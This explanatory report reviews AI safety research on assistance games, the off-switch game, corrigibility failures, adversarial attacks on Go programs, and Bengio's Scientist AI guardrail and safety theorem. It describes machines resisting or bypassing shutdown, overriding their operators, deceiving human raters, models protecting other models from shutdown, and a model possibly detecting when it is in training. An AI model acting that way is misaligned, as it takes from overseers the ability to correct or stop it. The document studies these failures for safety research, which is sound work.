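Suppose θ is 0.49, so that the person slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects people to act this way learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person. If the two players understand each other, the person makes one of each instead. The robot takes this as a sign that the preference is weak and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gains 4.1 from the robot's work by giving up 0.02 at the start.

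Sending this signal is better than making only staples when the total from a mixture, 51, exceeds the total from staples alone, 92(1 − θ). That happens when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, making only paperclips is better when θ is above 51/92. A person acting alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. The example therefore shows that demonstrating a task perfectly can be the wrong way to teach it. The team also tested the idea on simulated robots that had to find the valuable parts of a grid. Across 500 random sets of preferences, the robots inferred the goal more accurately from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations.

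The paper's best pair of strategies assumes that somebody can program both players, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "clearly infeasible in reality" when one player is a person. Calculating these strategies is also very hard, because the machine must plan for everything it might later learn. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. Even so, experiments before 2025 rarely had more than about ten possible goals.

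The idea was not wholly new either. In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues had published a model of a digital assistant that infers its user's goal, but they treated the user as part of the environment, so the user had no reason to teach the assistant. The Berkeley version added a user who adapts to the machine and a mathematical account of how that user teaches it.

The result is a theorem, so it could have been wrong and anyone can check it. Other researchers have used, extended and criticised it for a decade. It is a substantive result, but it establishes a way of stating the problem and does not show how to build the machine.

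### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game*, a second paper from 2016, bears most clearly on catastrophic risk. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it achieves nothing once it is off. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a machine's uncertainty about what people want could remove that reason.

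In their game, a machine is considering some action. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off. Or it can announce its plan and wait, in which case the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the machine gives a probability of 0.6 that the action is worth +1 to the person and 0.4 that it is worth −1. If the person never makes mistakes, the choices compare like this:

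| Machine's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Waiting is best because the person knows whether the action is good and will veto it only if it is bad. The paper's main theorem is that, whatever the machine believes, waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person is rational, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

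If the person answers wrongly with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e, or 0.6 − e. Waiting is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4.

The 0.4 follows from a rule that holds in this example whenever the action is more likely good than bad. The machine should wait only if the person's error rate is lower than the probability that the action is bad. A machine that is 99% sure its action is good should therefore ignore anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. The same trade-off appears in the paper's more realistic model of error, in which people rarely go wrong when the stakes are high. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

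Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible, because a machine that is too uncertain keeps stopping to ask or can't work out which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the machine has to choose from, so a safe level of doubt is likely to reduce its usefulness more in a more complicated job.

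The game is a toy model with one person, one machine and one decision. But it made explicit the assumptions in an argument that people had mostly conducted in words. The best evidence that this was useful is how quickly other people found assumptions to challenge.

### What happens when the machine is wrong about people

Suppose the action has a 0.6 chance of being good, but a programming error makes the machine put the chance at 0.99. The person errs 2% of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 0.98 and waiting 0.97, so it ignores the off switch. Acting is actually worth 0.2 and waiting 0.58, so the machine loses most of the value even though it followed the theory exactly.

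*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a more dramatic example. Ryan Carey was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older safety nonprofit also in Berkeley. In his game, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action therefore brings either a gain of 2 or a loss of 50. In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine then calculates a gain of 54 where the person would lose 50, so it takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it.

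The bug and the bad value of θ coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the average reward by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9 to the average, whatever the person does, so the total is negative. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that obeying would lose it a very large reward. If programmers force the machine to obey, the average rises to 0.9. But the faulty machine will still avoid the place where the person can press the switch if there is another route.

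Carey's underlying complaint is that people want an off switch for when everything else has failed, including the software that represents their preferences. A switch that works only if that software is right would fail when they need it. Carey wanted a small, separate shutdown module that was simple enough for engineers to verify and that the rest of the system would have no incentive to remove.

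CHAI accepted the objection. Russell's 2020 report says that the off-switch paper "does not fully resolve the issue", because a machine that wrongly believes it has perfect knowledge of people's preferences can still resist shutdown. The report maintains that the paper took "a bite out of" the problem and made its assumptions easier to discuss. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by CHAI's Andrew Critch and David Krueger, also acknowledges Carey's result. Other CHAI researchers later studied what happens when a robot has the wrong model of how people decide or of what they might want.

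CHAI's claim that a machine with doubts will let people switch it off is the part of its programme that bears most directly on losing control of AI. The claim turns out to depend on the machine having the right doubts, which makes it a real finding but a smaller one than a reader of the original theorem might have hoped for.

Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, who both have CHAI connections, narrowed the result further in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. They examined the assumptions that the game happens once, that the person is rational, and that asking the person carries no penalty. Minor changes to these assumptions could produce machines that were not corrigible, meaning they would not let people correct them or turn them off. However, they also saw signs of nearly corrigible behaviour that might still prevent the worst outcomes.

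MIRI raised a different objection, which it calls the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers to people because it has something to learn from them has no reason to defer once it has learned everything it can. If its picture of their preferences is still wrong, they can no longer correct it. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 10/3/22* (2022) reduces the dispute to an AI that sincerely tries to optimise human preferences and announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The off-switch paper had already conceded part of this, noting that a machine with other ways of learning what people want might disable the switch, collect the information and then decide for itself.

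Some defenders of assistance games aren't troubled by this, because they think a machine that really understood what people wanted would be right to overrule them now and then, as a parent overrules a toddler. That is fair if the machine's understanding is correct, but Carey's case is about a machine that has made a mistake and can't tell.

Later work from CHAI found trouble even when nobody has made a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, considered a machine and a person who know different things. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. The assistant doesn't know the version, but it can tell whether the code it has obtained is the old kind or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

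| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person, who can't see the code, does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which averages +1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to +1.75. So the best strategy for both has the assistant sometimes act without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational.

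Garber and colleagues proved that two obvious remedies, telling the person more and letting the person and machine exchange a limited amount of information, can lead the machine to defer less. It is safe to put one side in charge only if the other can pass on everything it has seen. When the machine bypasses the person in these games, the person benefits, so the machine isn't misbehaving by the game's standards. In practice, though, an advanced AI would often know things its operators don't, and they would struggle to tell a helpful override from a harmful one.

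More recently, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) at Princeton responded to the problem of wrong starting beliefs in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They studied a robot helping a person stack blocks into one of two shapes. At one point, the first shape allows a block only at the side, while the second allows one at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as if alone. When the person puts a block at the side, the probability the robot assigns to the first shape rises from b to 2b/(1 + b).

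If the robot starts with b = 0.3, b rises only to 0.46, and the robot builds the second shape. Whenever b starts below one third, no move by the person can stop the robot from building the wrong shape. The robot can avoid this mistake by assuming that the person is trying to show it which shape they want. Someone who wanted the second shape would have put a block on top, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that the person wants the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that, for a certain class of games, this reasoning identifies what the person wants in one step, whatever the robot believed at the start.

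This answers Carey's objection for an overconfident robot whose list includes the right shape. It doesn't help if the right shape is missing or if a bug has reversed the value of everything on the list.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, takes an approach closer to Carey's. It gives the machine five separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference and keeping the off switch usable ranked above the task itself. The machine no longer has to deduce from its own doubts that it should obey. Nayebi proved guarantees for this design in the off-switch game, including the version in which each side has private information. An outsider's decision to use CHAI's game for these proofs is good evidence that the game is useful, even though the design abandons CHAI's original reason for deferring.

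### Inverse reward design

CHAI applied the same reasoning to instructions. Engineers often train a machine with a reward function, a formula that scores what it does, and the machine usually follows that formula literally in every situation. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others published in 2017, the machine instead treats the formula as evidence of what the designer wanted.

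Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot on pavements and lawns and writes a formula that rewards short routes and penalises crossing grass. The formula doesn't mention ponds, because there were none in the tests. A robot that followed the formula literally would drive straight through one. With inverse reward design, the robot checks, for many possible sets of true preferences, whether a designer who held them would have written this formula for those tests. A designer would have written it whether or not they minded the robot getting wet, so the robot has no information about ponds and goes round them.

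Russell describes the resulting behaviour as appropriately risk-averse. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that in experiments the method made undesirable behaviour from badly specified rewards less likely. The method is sound but has only been demonstrated in small simulated worlds. It also requires a set of possible preferences, and nobody knows how to write one down for a machine that works in the open world.

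### Beating superhuman Go programs

CHAI's most striking experiment, which is unrelated to assistance games, tested whether a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human could still have a blind spot. Programs have played at that level since the late 2010s. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and nine colleagues, including Russell, published the results in 2023 as *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

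They attacked KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs available, by training a second program to play only against a fixed copy of it, with rewards only for winning. The second program never became good at Go, and amateurs could beat it, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to escape, although a moderately experienced human would have noticed.

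The team could have failed to find any weakness, and anyone can replay the games. The trick also worked against other strong Go programs without further training. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, had learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers tried to defend against the attack by adding examples of the ring to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues, several of them from the original team, tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

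This is the clearest substantive result published under CHAI's name. It corrected the natural belief that any system that beats every human must be reliable, and it led the program's developers to change their training. It matters for catastrophic risk because many safety plans depend on one AI system to supervise another, and a supervisor with a blind spot is of little use against a system that searches for one. The failure of three defences is discouraging because Go, with its fixed rules and clear winner, is an easy setting to defend.

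CHAI deserves only part of the credit. Gleave was finishing a doctorate there and helped to found a separate organisation, FAR.AI, and Wang was a student at MIT. But the experiment grew from earlier work at the centre. In a paper presented in 2020, Gleave, Russell and four others had shown that simulated robots with apparently reliable skills failed when an opponent, in one case a goalkeeper, moved strangely.

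### Assistance games with 10^400 goals

For years, nobody had made an assistance game work on anything complicated, which gave critics a reason to dismiss the idea. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues, a Berkeley team that includes Russell, tried one in the building game Minecraft. A person has a plan for a house, and an assistant helps build it without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

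The standard learning method failed. The assistant lost points because its early guesses about where to put blocks were mostly wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The team's own program, AssistanceZero, uses part of its neural network to predict what the finished house looks like and what the person will do next. It then uses these predictions to search through possible moves, much as a chess program does.

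The program also needed a simulated person to practise with. To make one, the team recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, then combined imitation of their moves with some planning. Simulated people who played as well as possible built much faster than real people and predicted their moves badly. This matters for the theory because Carey had warned about machines that misread people.

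| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | none |
| Trained to imitate a human helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real people then built the same house several times with different helpers and rated each helper out of 5. They gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. Players especially liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player knocked out a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

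The experiment could easily have failed, and the team released its code. It shows that a machine can infer one goal out of an enormous number by watching someone work, which is more than any earlier assistance game had done. It doesn't show that assistance games are better than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the ranking method Ouyang's team applied to language models, because the comparison covered only the imitation stage before the ranking. The team left out the ranking because it judged that people couldn't sensibly rank single moves in Minecraft.

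The safety claims also went untested. Laidlaw's team argues that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, since the machine's reward depends on what the person wants and not on the rating the person gives. No experiment gave the assistant a chance to deceive anyone or resist shutdown. The team did try rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed, and noticed that this could give a machine a reason to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

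The general problem is still open. In July 2026 Lazarski and Fernández Fisac wrote that computing the best strategies in an assistance game is in general intractable, meaning that no computer could do it in a reasonable time. AssistanceZero only approximates these strategies, so the proofs about ideal players don't automatically apply to it.

### Language models

Laidlaw's team left language models to future work but sketched how the method might apply to them. Each message in a conversation would count as a move, the user's task would be the hidden goal, and a second language model, given the task, would judge the result. A coding assistant might have to pass tests that the user couldn't see, which would encourage it to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed.

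Other groups have begun to try this. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) dropped the fixed list of goals, because people often work out what they want during a conversation. Their program keeps a changing list of possible goals in plain English and uses simulated users to judge how likely each one is. It followed users' intentions better than programs that didn't keep track of goals. Hadfield-Menell, by then a professor at MIT, is one of the paper's four authors. He and Fernández Fisac, who is now at Princeton, both worked on assistance games at Berkeley, so their papers show that the idea has spread beyond Berkeley but are weaker evidence of outside use than Nayebi's.

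Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the 2016 papers, has also worked on an alternative that avoids guessing the user's goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to increase a person's ability to bring about changes of any kind, and to step aside when an important decision comes up. With this help, a simulated programmer's success rate on hard coding problems was on average 192% higher than with a conventionally trained assistant, or nearly three times as high. The team also ran a study with 18 real users. This is a practical result about language models, but the method does not infer preferences, which was central to CHAI's original proposal.

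In 2024, the CHAI research closest to the systems that companies sell was on the flaws of RLHF. *When Your AIs Deceive You* considered human raters who can't see everything the machine has done. Training on their ratings can produce a machine whose work looks good but has hidden faults. The argument applies wherever people reward what they can see, whichever company's model they are training.

The most direct application of the assistance game to current products is deciding when to ask the user a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the game to language-model agents that can both talk with users and act for them. Before acting on a vague request, such an agent should weigh what it would gain from asking what the user meant. The reasoning is the same as in the off-switch game, with a question in place of the switch. The calculation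 requires designers to first fix a model of how users talk, and the agent's choices are the best ones only if real users behave like the model.

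## What have Yoshua Bengio's change of direction and LawZero produced?

Yoshua Bengio would rather build the core of an AI system without any goals, whereas Russell's centre wants machines whose goal is to help people. Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true, and separate software would decide what to do with the estimates. LawZero exists mainly to build Scientist AI. Its main product so far, released in July 2026, is a theory with a safety theorem that depends on still untested premises.

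### A change of subject

In the spring of 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that apart from policy work he spent basically all his time on Scientist AI. His policy work has included chairing the International AI Safety Report and helping to draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In an open letter to his former students, Bengio (2026) admitted that before ChatGPT he had played down colleagues' warnings.

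The technical work started later than the public warnings. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Patriquin (2026) dates the beginning of what became LawZero to the spring of 2024. Bengio had the general idea by then, but he turned it into mathematics over only about eight months, starting in mid-2025.

Bengio's publications have moved in the same direction. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory and cites nine other works that he wrote or co-wrote. Of the seven from 2024 onwards, six deal with the risks of AI systems in their title or abstract. The two from before 2023 are about how machines can learn cause and effect. Counting everything he published in 2022 and in 2025 would be a better measure, because a paper on safety naturally cites other work on safety.

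Only one of the six safety works reports a new experiment, and it dates from 2026. Two of the others are editions of the International AI Safety Report, and three are position papers or proposals.

Much of the new programme applies Bengio's earlier research on causes and probabilities to a different problem, so his change of subject is less of a break than it appears from the count. The one recent work outside safety is on teaching language models to sample hidden steps of reasoning, and Bengio's team cites it as a precedent for part of Scientist AI.

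### Money and staff

Donors gave LawZero US$30 million for its launch. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives the sum as $40 million, which is about the same amount in Canadian dollars. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, reported that total funding had passed US$35 million by August 2025. According to LawZero (2025), the Gates Foundation's grant was for safety benchmarks and algorithms. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had also donated computing resources.

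Public money followed the donations. When The Logic published *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, LawZero could not yet say how much it wanted. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, roughly six times what donors had given. Riehl reported that the money would pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, run with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

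By July 2026 LawZero's staff had grown to about 40. Sam Ramadori, its executive director, told Patriquin it could reach 100 within a year and well over 300 later.

The government commitment was less than three months old in early December 2026, so it can't have paid for much research yet. It is fairer to judge LawZero's results so far against the US$35 million, which is about six times the grant that opened CHAI. Bengio thinks hundreds of millions are enough for a proof of concept, but training a full-size model from scratch would cost billions. He hopes a successful demonstration would persuade companies or governments to pay for that.

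### Scientist AI, step by step

Companies first train a language model to predict human-written text, then reward it for answers that people like. Bengio thinks both stages can give a model goals that nobody chose. It may pick up the human drive to survive by imitating people, and it may learn to flatter or deceive to earn approval. As evidence about imitation, he cites experiments in which models disobeyed instructions in order to protect other models from shutdown, which brought them no obvious reward but resembles what a person might do for a friend.

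Scientist AI would use much the same text and the same kinds of neural network, but with different labels on the data and a different training objective.

The first step is labelling, in which software would turn each piece of text into a statement that is definitely true or false, usually a record that somebody said something. For the claim that the Earth is flat and constantly accelerating upward, it would store the statement that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim isn't. It would even store "Hello!" as a record that a particular person said it. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements would be stored as plain facts.

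A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate the probability that one statement is true, given others. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach from the data and a set of starting assumptions. The Predictor has to explain the records and not just continue them, so whenever a record contains somebody's claim, it must estimate the probability that the claim is true as part of the explanation.

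Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Predictor starts with a 10% probability that a herbal pill cures colds, and ten online shops then say that it does. If all ten copied one manufacturer's leaflet, their statements count as one. If the manufacturer would have printed the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false, the probability that the pill works rises only to 11%. If ten independent laboratories had reported the cure instead, each with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.2 if it weren't, the probability would rise above 99.99%. A system that only learned what people tend to write about the pill could fail to distinguish these cases.

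Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, objected that current models already reject most conspiracy theories. Bengio accepted this but said the models still repeat biases most people share.

For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system averages over several sets of statements. People can read the steps, which should make hidden reasoning easier to detect.

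Most of the plain facts would come from mathematics, programs and science, while the questions that matter most for safety are about people. Bengio says the facts are there chiefly to teach the system the difference between "X is true" and "someone said X". Users could then ask whether a claim about politics is true and get an answer about the claim itself, not about what people say. One of the theory's untested assumptions is that this distinction carries over from mathematics to politics. If it doesn't, Bengio expects the Predictor to give uncertain answers rather than confidently wrong ones. That would be safer, but a system that gives uncertain answers about most human affairs wouldn't be much use for supervising AI agents.

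### No reward for consequences

The most important rule is that, in training, developers may score the Predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data. They may not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after it gave its answers.

Earlier researchers had also proposed "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Bengio says they assumed an oracle would be trained by rewarding accurate forecasts. He thinks this is dangerous because the oracle could benefit from lying now if the lie made the world easier to predict later. In the extreme case, a world without people would be very easy to predict. A climate model has no such incentive, since it produces the same forecast regardless of what people will do with it. Bengio once showed a slide with only the words "Reinforcement learning is evil" to a room of specialists in reinforcement learning,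 the method of training by reward.

Bengio and his co-authors call their rule consequence invariance and define it mathematically. The definition involves swapping, throughout, possible futures that are equally likely under the starting assumptions. Training obeys the rule if it treats a predictor and its swapped version in exactly the same way.

In one of their examples, a marker starts at 0 and moves left or right along a line, and published forecasts influence each step. A predictor that steered the marker to +5 from both sides would have a mirror image that steered it to −5. Training that follows the rule can't favour one over the other, and a predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't steer to +5 at all. It could still steer to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The rule therefore blocks many hidden goals but not all of them, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

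Following the rule would also be awkward for a business, because companies routinely compare versions of a model by how users respond, and picking a version that way would break the rule.

Some forecasts can make themselves come true. If voters trusted the system enough, for example, it could correctly predict victory for either candidate in an election. The Predictor would therefore predict what would happen if the system published a particular forecast. Ordinary code around the Predictor would then choose among the forecasts that would come true if published, using written rules that people can inspect.

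### The guardrail

The same outer code includes a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm would be if the system released the answer, and how likely if it stayed silent. It compares the two using log-odds. For a probability p, these are

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that the threshold is 0.2 and the risk of harm is 1% if the system gives no answer. The system would withhold an answer that raised the risk to 1.5%, which adds 0.41 to the log-odds, but release one that raised it to 1.1%, which adds only about 0.1.

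Small increases can add up. If twenty answers each added that 0.1, the risk would rise from 1% to about 6.5%, even though the guardrail had passed every one. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and treat the safety of the whole series as a separate condition that developers would have to check for each use. They suggest sharing a total risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to later work.

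LawZero plans to offer the guardrail first. It would sit between another company's AI agent and the outside world and block actions that the Predictor rated too risky. According to Patriquin, LawZero hasn't decided what its eventual product will be, but it could be a complete alternative to ChatGPT.

### The safety theorem

Even with a sound objective, training might by chance produce a Predictor whose errors allow a catastrophe. The theorem limits the probability of that, using a narrow definition of danger. Designers choose a harm, such as the system escaping human control. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers.

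Next, sort all possible Predictors into bands, so that those in the same band have nearly the same training score. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000 (both invented), the probability would be at most one in a billion. If C were a trillion, the limit would be 1, which no probability can exceed anyway.

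The proof takes only a few lines. Within each band, the dangerous share can't exceed C × R, so the average over all the bands can't either. The theorem is just algebra once one accepts that C is limited, as its authors say. The bound's usefulness therefore depends on whether C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either directly.

The argument for a small C is that training never takes consequences into account, so it has no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that it rewards. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for such features in experiments.

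They also offer a weaker result for readers who doubt their claim about C. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the perfect reasoner's probabilities, and the system becomes as safe as a perfect reasoner behind the same guardrail. But this result doesn't cover how a Predictor behaves before training is complete, and no real training run reaches perfection.

The theorem meets two of the tests for a substantive result because others can check it and it bears directly on catastrophic risk. Its proof is simple and unlikely to be where the result fails, so the main scientific claim is that R and C are small, which experiments could refute. Outsiders have had only a few months to build on the work.

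### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The argument that R is small starts from the idea that a catastrophe takes many mistakes that fit together. Bengio's team gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to miss the danger in 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 mistakes in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20000.

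The weak point is the assumption that the mistakes are independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a smaller plan needs only twenty mistakes, each with probability 0.1. If they are independent, the probability of all twenty is 0.1^20, or 10^−20. But if one Predictor in a hundred has a single flaw that causes all twenty, such as a general tendency to underrate one kind of harm, the probability is at least 0.01, which is a billion billion times higher. Similarly, the ten statements in the herbal pill example counted as one because they had the same source.

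Bengio and colleagues know this. They present 10^−20000 only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. An appendix gives a more careful estimate for the share of dangerous Predictors in a band:

share ≤ exp(K + ln N − d × Ψ)

Here d is roughly the number of questions the Predictor can answer, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous Predictors become rarer as d grows. N is the number of error patterns that could cause the harm. K allows for any bias towards danger in the untrained network or the training.

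If K and ln N add up to 100, d is a million and Ψ is 0.001, the exponent is 100 − 1,000, or −900, and the share is at most about 10^−391. If the harmful errors tend to occur together, so that Ψ is only 0.0001, the exponent is 100 − 100, or zero, and the limit is 1. A tenfold decrease in Ψ, which nobody has measured, therefore replaces near-certainty with no guarantee. According to the appendix, the estimate can fail in this way when the harmful errors have little effect on the training score.

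The flaw that worries safety researchers most is a hidden goal, because a single goal could produce thousands of errors that fit together. Bengio's team replies that a hidden goal would either show in the Explainer's readable steps or cause repeated errors on safety questions, which training penalises. The argument is reasonable, and the rules require training to give safety questions real weight. But a few well-placed errors might barely change an average score, and the team concedes that beliefs a network never puts into words could escape both checks.

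Bengio's simpler version of the argument is less convincing. He told 80,000 Hours, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net? Not much, right?" A random network is harmless because it can't do anything well. But R also covers the bands with good training scores, where networks predict the world very accurately. Random networks almost never fall in those bands, so researchers can't sample the networks there to see how many are dangerous. The paper states this stronger requirement clearly, but Bengio leaves it out of the interview.

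Researchers could test the claim that R is small by training many Predictors, attacking them and looking for dangerous ones with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim, though it could still be false if they found none.

### What the theory leaves out

The most practical gap is at the first step, where Bengio and colleagues list what the labelling software must do but supply no finished algorithm for it. Their cautious default is to treat anything doubtful only as a record that somebody said it. Hard cases are still easy to find. For example, a table of hospital results might look like measurements, but someone typed it in and may have made it up. Bengio expects a small percentage of errors to matter little. That seems plausible for scattered mistakes, but less so if someone deliberately plants false measurements, a case the analysis excludes.

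The theorem also measures danger by the perfect reasoner's probabilities rather than by what would really happen, so even a perfect reasoner may miss a hazard if the data contain no sign of it. Ryan Carey raised a similar problem with CHAI's off switch, which could fail when the machine's model of people's preferences was wrong. Scientist AI has an advantage because its guardrail is separate, readable code, but the guardrail still relies on the Predictor's estimates.

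People must also choose which harm to guard against. The researchers call this very difficult, and say that a definition that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They hope their own task is easier, because training never optimises the Predictor against the definition. The Predictor can also evaluate several readings of a vague phrase, and the system can withhold an answer if any plausible reading looks dangerous enough.

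The guarantee assumes that silence is the safe choice, which wouldn't be true for a system that runs a power grid. It also doesn't cover misuse of an honest Predictor, isolated mistakes, agents built on a Predictor, or several Predictors working together. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists several of these exclusions for general readers and describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

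The claim in the same statement that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety" goes further than the evidence. The mathematics gives a reason to hope that one kind of training serves both aims, but a guardrail that withholds risky answers makes a system less useful whenever it withholds a harmless one. Only a working model could show how often that happens.

### Experiments so far

LawZero's clearest experiment tested existing language models, not Scientist AI. LawZero's *Research* describes how Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi and colleagues, including Bengio, disturbed the activations of several models, which are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. For one sentence in a passage, they either added random noise to the activations or blanked some of them out, which imitates a training technique called dropout. They then used a multiple-choice question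 to ask the model which sentence they had disturbed.

The models came from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families and had 8 to 32 billion parameters. All of them could easily find the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn to tell dropout from noise when the prompt included labelled examples. One model, Qwen3-32B, could do this to some extent without examples, and did better as the disturbance grew stronger. Its accuracy fell when the researchers swapped the labels in the examples, which suggests that it already connected each kind of disturbance with the right name.

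Developers have used dropout during training but not normally afterwards, so a model that can detect it might be able to tell that it is in training, and could then behave well only during training. The experiment doesn't show that any model does this. The models answered a direct question about a disturbance, which is very different from noticing one unprompted and acting on it.

Still, the models could have failed the test, and other laboratories can repeat it on models whose weights anyone can download. The result is a modest but real finding about a catastrophic risk. It would be just as interesting if Scientist AI never worked, so it is poor evidence for LawZero's main idea.

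Bengio also said in the 80,000 Hours interview that when his team gave open models a little extra training on almost anything, most of them scored worse on standard benchmarks. He suspects that their makers had prepared them for those particular tests. Extra training can also make a network forget unrelated skills, so the drop alone doesn't prove this. Either way, it makes his next experiments harder, because he needs to show that his method doesn't reduce a model's abilities.

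He has two such experiments in mind. One would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. The other would continue training a large existing model with LawZero's data and objective, and measure whether deception falls as training goes on. The second would be much cheaper and produce a more capable system, but the theorem wouldn't apply because it covers only models trained from scratch.

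Wiblin asked whether LawZero could soon train a "really scrappy version", and Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan. NVIDIA's July 2026 donation was meant for training and testing core components. In late November, LawZero still described Scientist AI on its research page as something it was building towards, and presented no working prototype or results from one there.

### Critics and replies

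One objection is that a pure predictor could easily become an agent. A user could ask it how likely each of a thousand actions was to achieve some goal, then carry out the most promising one. Bengio agrees, and intends to build an agent in roughly this way. He would train the agent and the guardrail together in the same network, so that training never pushes the agent towards actions where the guardrail is unsure of its own judgment. He says the same kind of mathematics gives this agent similar guarantees. But the July paper doesn't prove this, and its own guarantee excludes agents, so the safety argument does not yet cover the product most customers want.

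A person could also remove the guardrail on purpose. Bengio has no technical answer to this and thinks preventing it will require international agreements. He now thinks a small group is more likely to use AI to seize power than people are to lose control of AI by accident, partly because he believes he has found a way to prevent such an accident.

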